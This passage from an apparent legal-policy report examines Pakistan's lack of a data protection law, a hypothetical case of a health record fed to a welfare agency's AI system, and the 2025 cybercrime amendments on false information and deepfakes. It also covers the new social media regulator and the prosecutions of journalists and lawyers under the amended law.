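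These rights would be difficult to enforce. Clause 11.3 gives effect to them "as provided by applicable personal data protection law", but Pakistan has no such law. Public bodies would have to report breaches to an authority that does not exist. The PDA would write the standards, approve exceptions and order corrections, but it disclaims responsibility for supervising individuals' data rights. The policy sets no fines. The lawyer Saleem Ullah observes in his column *A data policy without a spine* (2026) that the policy grants rights "on one page" and states on another that nobody has the legal power to enforce them.

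A statute could create an offence, give a regulator power to investigate ministries and give citizens a right to complain to that regulator. A ministry cannot do any of these through a policy alone, and it can amend a policy without going to Parliament. The PDA might be able to enforce parts of this policy through the Masterplan, but that procedure gives citizens no role either.

The Digital Rights Foundation therefore wanted the government to delay WASL, the planned national data exchange, until the bill was law and an independent regulator was working. It pointed to Kenya, where the High Court halted a digital identity scheme in 2021 because the government had not carried out a mandatory data protection impact assessment. In 2019 a Jamaican court struck down an entire identity law over weak privacy safeguards. The Jamaican case is the closer parallel because no Pakistani statute requires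 an impact assessment, so a challenger would have to rely on the Constitution.

Meanwhile, on 10 August 2026 the cabinet approved an Information Security Framework with minimum cybersecurity standards and central monitoring. The framework may help keep hackers out, but it does not address an official who shares a record with permission. Malik (2026) reports in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI, Cybersecurity* that a new clause in the Rules of Business, which govern how federal ministries work, requires federal bodies to consult the IT Ministry on their use of AI and the protection of their data. The ministry could raise objections early in these consultations, but a duty to consult is weaker than a duty to obtain approval.

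### A health record reaches an AI system

Suppose the federal Health Ministry shares a man's medical record with a welfare agency. The agency enters it into an AI system, which classifies him as fit to work and stops his disability payment.

His first problem today would be finding out, because no general data protection law obliges either body to tell him. He could request information about the system under the Right of Access to Information Act, 2017, but the Digital Rights Foundation cites studies in which most such requests went unanswered.

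If he did find out, he could petition a High Court under Article 14 of the Constitution, which protects "the dignity of man and, subject to law, the privacy of home". Chambers treats this as a general right to privacy. His lawyer would still have to persuade the court that the right covers a record in a government database, and the government could argue that a statute allowed the sharing. If the exchange took place under the Digital Nation Act, he would also have to overcome that Act's bar on court challenges.

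The cybercrime law, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016 (PECA), would probably not help against a transfer of personal data between two public bodies. It lets people complain when someone obtains or uses their identity information without authorisation, and ask the telecoms regulator to block or destroy that information. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan* cites this provision because the country has no data protection authority. The provision is better suited to a stolen database, since two public bodies would both say that they had authorised the transfer.

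Under the 2023 draft, he could do more:

1. He could ask both bodies what data they held and how they were using it.
2. He could object that he gave the record to a doctor for treatment. The bill would prohibit sharing data even with a government organisation without the person's permission, The Express Tribune reported.
3. He could challenge the decision as automated, unless an official had taken a real part in it.
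4. He could complain to the body responsible and, if that failed, to the data commission. He would have to certify that he had not taken the matter to a court or any other forum.

The agency's best defence would be that it was exercising "functions conferred by law". If the data commission accepted a broad reading of that defence, most sharing between ministries would be lawful and the rule on permission would have little effect. If it rejected the defence, it could impose a fine of up to $500,000 for misusing sensitive data, or $1 million if the record counted as critical. But a ministry would pay the fine with public money, and he would receive nothing under the fining clauses.

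His case would be simpler if the AI system ran on a foreign server and the record was critical, because the localisation rule would then apply whatever the agency's purpose. If he had consented to the sharing, he could withdraw his consent and the agency would have to stop. But under section 23, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so he might have no claim over a model the agency had already trained on his record.

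## The 2025 cybercrime amendments, false information and deepfakes

Parliament wrote PECA in 2016 to target hackers, fraudsters and harassers, so it would offer little protection when one public body passes a person's medical record to another. It created offences of unauthorised access to data, electronic forgery and fraud, misuse of identity information, cyberstalking, hate speech and cyberterrorism. Section 20 covered attacks on a person's dignity and section 21 covered sexual images. The Federal Investigation Agency investigated these crimes, and the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecoms regulator, could block content. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025 (the 2025 PECA amendment) made spreading false information a crime and gave investigation and content blocking to new bodies.

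### A week in January

Law Minister Azam Nazeer Tarar introduced the bill in the National Assembly on behalf of the interior minister on 22 January 2025, as a supplementary agenda item, according to Dawn's *Standing Committee on Interior to take up Peca (Amendment) bill today*. The assembly passed it the next day. Such TV reported that the opposition had already walked out and that the vote took minutes. Reporters left the press gallery in protest. The Senate passed the bill on 28 January, along with the Digital Nation Act, and the president signed it on 29 January.

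*Pakistan plans registration for social media platforms and major content creators* (Raza, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the law minister described the changes as the result of 18 months of consultations. Human Rights Watch (2025) had complained that the government excluded civil society groups and the private sector. Both accounts could be true if officials mostly consulted each other, but in either case the assembly had about a day to consider the bill.

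### What counts as a crime under section 26A

Section 26A, as enacted in the *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), applies to anyone who intentionally disseminates, publicly exhibits or transmits information through an information system. Forwarding a false video to a WhatsApp group is therefore an offence under this section, but making one and keeping it on a laptop is not.

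The information must be "false or fake", and the Act defines neither word. It is unclear how a court would treat a forecast, an exaggeration or an allegation that nobody can yet prove. There is no exemption for satire, journalism or someone who quickly posts a correction.

The person must know that the information is false or have "reason to believe" that it is. The second test is much wider. Someone who honestly believed a clip was real but ignored obvious signs of fakery could be guilty, because "intentionally" refers to the act of sharing and does not require an intent to deceive.

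The information must also be likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest among the public, whether or not it does. This requirement should exclude most private lies, but "unrest" is loose enough to cover a report that leads people to protest.

The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of Rs2 million (about $7,000), or both. A change to section 43 may matter more to the accused. It adds section 26A and the older dignity offence in section 20 to the offences for which investigators can arrest without a warrant and bail is at the court's discretion. A person can therefore spend weeks in custody before any court considers whether the post was false.

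### The new bodies

| Body | Task | Members | State by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority (the social media regulator) | Orders platforms to remove content, enlists platforms, can block them | Nine: a chairperson, the interior secretary, the heads of the broadcasting and telecoms regulators, and five appointees from journalism, software, law, social media and business | Constituted in March 2026; no budget, office or staff in July; new chairman in October |
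| Social Media Complaint Council | Receives complaints from the public | Five, including a senior IT Ministry official | Not known to exist |
| Social Media Protection Tribunal | Hears appeals against the regulator, and cases against platforms that ignore it | Three: a chairman qualified to be a High Court judge, a journalist and a software engineer | Not set up in July |
| National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) | Investigates and prosecutes PECA offences | A director general on a single three-year term, and staff | Working |

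The regulator can order a platform to remove nine kinds of content. Some are familiar from other countries, such as incitement to violence, promotion of terrorism and illegal pornography. Others are much broader. The first, in the statute's words, is anything "against the ideology of Pakistan, etc." The list also includes "aspersions" against any person, and specifically names judges, the armed forces and members of parliament. The Act defines an aspersion as false and harmful information that damages a reputation.

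The list also includes false content, even if it is unlikely to cause panic, so the regulator can remove a post that would not be a crime. The test is confused because it requires sufficient reason to believe that the content "may" be false "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Anyone aggrieved by false information can apply to the regulator, which must decide within 24 hours. The section does not require the regulator to hear from the person who posted the information. In urgent cases the chairperson can order blocking without the other members, but they must approve the order within 48 hours. The regulator can also block a whole platform until it complies.

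A person who disagrees with the regulator can appeal to the tribunal, which has 90 days to decide, and then to the Supreme Court within 60 days, bypassing the High Courts. The federal government appoints the tribunal's members and six of the regulator's nine members, and the other three are officials. The government can also give the regulator binding directives on policy, and its decision on what counts as "policy" is final. It can remove the members for misconduct only after a conviction, but it can also remove them for "inefficiency", which the Act does not define.

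Setting all this up has been slow. The government appointed Ayaz Shaukat, Islamabad's advocate general, as chairman in March 2026. In July, officials said the regulator was still waiting for money to hire anyone, according to *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office* (Jehangir Nasir, 2026). The article also mentions fines of up to Rs500 million, but that figure is not in the Act. The Act leaves the regulator to prescribe its own fines. By 31 October, the Interior Ministry had appointed a different chairman for a five-year term, Syed Azfar Ali Nasir, a lawyer and former caretaker minister in Punjab, according to *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan's social media regulatory authority* (Mahmood, 2026). The regulator is not known to have issued any orders.

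The delay makes the PTA's interim authority legally uncertain. Section 50A keeps the PTA in charge until "the establishment" of the new regulator. If the March appointments counted as establishment, the PTA lost its stand-in role before its successor could operate, but if establishment requires a functioning body, the PTA kept the role. A platform resisting a PTA blocking order under these powers could argue the first reading. As long as there is no tribunal, someone whose post is removed can appeal only by filing a constitutional petition in a High Court.

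### Two deepfakes

The 2025 PECA amendment mentions neither deepfakes nor AI, but it still covers deepfakes because they are a kind of false information, however they are made. Asad Baig complained that the AI Bill ignored deepfakes, which is true of the amendment only in its wording.

Suppose someone clones the finance minister's voice and posts a clip in which the minister seems to tell colleagues that banks will freeze deposits on Monday. Section 26A fits this case well because the clip is fake, its maker knows it, and it could plausibly cause a run on the banks. Users who share the clip could also be liable if they had reason to doubt it.

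If the fake clip instead showed the minister insulting a coalition partner, the public would probably not panic. Prosecutors could turn to section 20, which punishes knowingly spreading false information that intimidates someone or harms their reputation or privacy. But the Islamabad High Court struck out the words on reputation in April 2022, so prosecutors there would have to argue that an invented conversation invaded the minister's privacy. The regulator could act more easily, by ordering the clip's removal as fake content or as an aspersion.

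The second case is a sexual deepfake of a woman who is not a public figure, posted online by a former colleague. Section 26A does not fit, because her humiliation does not cause fear or disorder among the public. Section 21 of the 2016 Act is much closer. It covers anyone who publicly displays or transmits material that "superimposes a photograph of the face" of a person over a sexually explicit image or video. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to Rs5 million, or both. Parliament wrote this section before the term "deepfake" existed, but it accurately describes early deepfakes, which swapped faces.

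The section describes newer deepfakes less well. An AI model can generate the whole video, including the face, so a defence lawyer could argue that the video contains no photograph and that nobody superimposed anything. A court would probably reject this argument, given the section's obvious purpose. But courts usually read criminal offences narrowly, which leaves some doubt that Parliament could remove with one sentence.

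Her practical difficulties are worse than her legal ones:

1. She can complain to the platform, which must have an accessible complaints procedure. The Act sets no deadline for its answer.
2. She can ask the regulator to remove the video, either as false information, with a decision due in 24 hours, or as obscene content. In July 2026 the regulator had no staff to read her application.
3. If the platform ignored a removal order, the regulator could go to the tribunal, but in July there was none.
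4. She can report the man to the NCCIA. That month a Senate panel summoned the agency's chief over slow handling of complaints and failures of its online portal, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Senate panel summons NCCIA chief over cybercrime delays*.

Only the last of these could get the man punished, and a conviction months later would not remove the copies other people had already made.

### Who owns a face

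In *Deepfakes and Digital Identity*, an article for the law school of the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), Maham Nasir argues that a test based on intent is structurally unfit for deepfakes because the harm comes from the manipulation itself. Nasir also points out that Pakistani law has no definition of a deepfake, no right over one's own likeness and no protection after death. Nasir adds that platforms' detection systems are trained mainly on English, so they miss fakes in Urdu and regional languages.

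Nasir's model is a June 2025 proposal to amend Denmark's copyright law. It would give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their voice and appearance until 50 years after their death. A victim would not have to prove a crime before demanding that a platform remove an imitation. Parody and satire would generally be exempt.

The criticism of requiring intent is right about removal, because a woman who wants a video taken down should not have to prove what the poster was thinking. But dropping intent from an offence punishable by prison would criminalise people who shared a fake in good faith, and section 26A is already too close to that. The Danish approach avoids the problem because its main remedy is removal. Nasir also recommends a national authority to enforce removal requests. The 2025 PECA amendment had already created one with a 24-hour deadline, but it has no employees.

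Nasir writes that nearly 68% of Pakistani women who face deepfake harassment are asked why they were online or posted photographs. The study cited for this figure examined public attitudes towards rape victims. It supports the general point that victims are blamed, but it did not measure what happens to victims of deepfakes.

Punjab's 2026 draft law on performers' voices and faces is narrower than the Danish proposal. Actors and singers have a commercial interest in stopping a studio or advertiser from copying them. A law limited to performers would not help the woman in the example, who has never sold her image and only wants the video removed.

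### How the authorities have used the law

The best-known case is that of Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, a married couple who are both human rights lawyers. On 24 January 2026 an Islamabad sessions court sentenced them to a total of 17 years over social media posts, according to Dawn's *Day after dramatic arrest, Imaan and Hadi handed jail sentence* (2026). The prosecution alleged that posts from 2021 to 2025 incited ethnic hatred and falsely implicated the armed forces in terrorism and enforced disappearances. Tahaffuz's *PECA Case # 137935 The State Vs Imaan Zainab Mazari*, a summary of the judgment, records fines of Rs36 million each.

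Only two of the 17 years were for false information under Section 26A, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). The other 15 were for offences that had been in PECA since 2016, with ten years for cyberterrorism and five for glorifying an offence. The Constitution bars punishment for acts that were legal at the time, so the new offence could apply only to posts made on or after 29 January 2025.

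The Supreme Court suspended the sentences on 17 September, according to Geo News' *SC suspends Imaan Mazari, husband's sentences in controversial tweets case* (2026). The suspension was not an acquittal, and proceedings in the Islamabad High Court were still pending, according to Dunya News' *SC grants bail to Imaan Mazari, Hadi Ali* (2026). On 6 November the couple appealed against a separate ten-year sentence over the removal of barriers and asked for bail. The Express Tribune's *Imaan, Hadi challenge 10-year sentence in IHC* (2026) concerns only the barriers case, though some headlines make the two cases easy to confuse.

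Journalists have also faced cases. In June 2026 the NCCIA accused Razi Tahir of posting false information on X, and a court granted him eight days' bail, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*. In July the NCCIA held Rehan Tariq on a six-day remand over a podcast that allegedly hurt religious sentiments and stoked sectarian tension, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Rehan Tariq remanded in PECA case*. Journalism Pakistan's *Who protects journalists from misuse of PECA in Pakistan?* reports PECA cases and raids against three journalists in Quetta that autumn. No verdict is known in any of these cases.

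Reliable totals are harder to find. Maham Nasir cites press reports that Lahore police registered more than 23 PECA cases within 24 hours in April 2025, and that by September more than 350 people faced what one newspaper called "illegal cases". These figures cover all of PECA, so they do not show how often anyone has used section 26A. The word "illegal" may have some basis, because section 30 allows only authorised NCCIA officers to investigate PECA offences. Other forces can work with them in a joint team, but a case that a provincial force investigated alone is open to challenge.

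Nasir also cites a Dawn report from February 2025 that Punjab police had filed three PECA cases over deepfakes. The police evidently consider the law broad enough to cover AI-made content, but the outcomes of the cases are not known. According to Nasir, most cases since the amendment concern misleading information and hate content rather than synthetic media.

### Disinformation or criticism

Amnesty International objected to the "vague and ambiguous framing" of the new offence and to PECA's record, and expected the amendment to increase government control of online speech. Human Rights Watch wanted Parliament to repeal or reform the amendment because it defines false information only by the alarm it might cause. Tahaffuz calls PECA a law "widely misused to suppress online expression". Shmyla Khan argues that Pakistani plans to regulate AI are mostly plans to control content. Her argument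 fits this law better than the AI Bill.

The Pakistan Federal Union of Journalists announced protests and a boycott of assembly sessions, and its secretary general, Arshad Ansari, promised to go to court. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, told the reporters in the press lobby that the law was not draconian and would protect print and television journalists, according to The News' *NA passes controversial Peca amendment bill*. He said its purpose was to make people on social media answerable to someone.

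Nothing in section 26A supports the promise to journalists. The section applies to "whoever" spreads false information through "any information system", which includes a newspaper's website. The minister may have meant that the government would choose not to prosecute the established press, but a reporter cannot rely on that in court.

The law minister made a better case in November 2026. He compared a false report to a bullet that nobody can recall once fired, and argued that a later correction might never repair a person's reputation. This is true, and it is a strong argument for fast removal and compensation. But it does not explain why the new crime depends on public unrest. That requirement protects the state's interest in order and leaves out the private victim he described.

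The union challenged the amendment in the Islamabad High Court in February 2025. No court is known to have suspended or struck down section 26A since. Courts were still applying the section a year later, and the government was still appointing people under the amendment in October 2026.

### Platforms and creators

Raza reports that at the same seminar in November 2026, Interior Minister Mohsin Naqvi announced plans to go further by making social media platforms, streaming services and major content creators register. Each platform would also have to name a representative in Pakistan. Naqvi gave no timetable for registration and did not define a "major" creator. He also called for closer cooperation on deepfakes.

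Under existing law, the regulator can require a social media platform to "enlist" and can attach conditions. But the Act's definition of a platform does not obviously cover a person who posts videos on somebody else's platform, or a streaming service that shows only its own films. Registering them would probably need another amendment.

Khawaja was more cautious at the seminar, where she wanted public awareness, dialogue with platforms and corrective action to come before any ban or shutdown. Attaullah Tarar told journalists that companies were setting up offices in Pakistan. This would help with one of Maham Nasir's concerns, that Pakistani courts cannot reach platforms with no local presence.

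Senator Anusha Rahman, who was the minister in charge of IT when Parliament passed PECA, has since brought a bill to amend the rules in section 38 on when a service provider is liable for what its users do. At present a provider is liable only if it had specific knowledge of an offence and wilfully took part in it. Failing to act is not enough. If inaction became enough for liability, the woman in the example could put real pressure on a platform that ignored her complaint. Platforms would also have a reason to delete anything that a minister called false, even if it was true.
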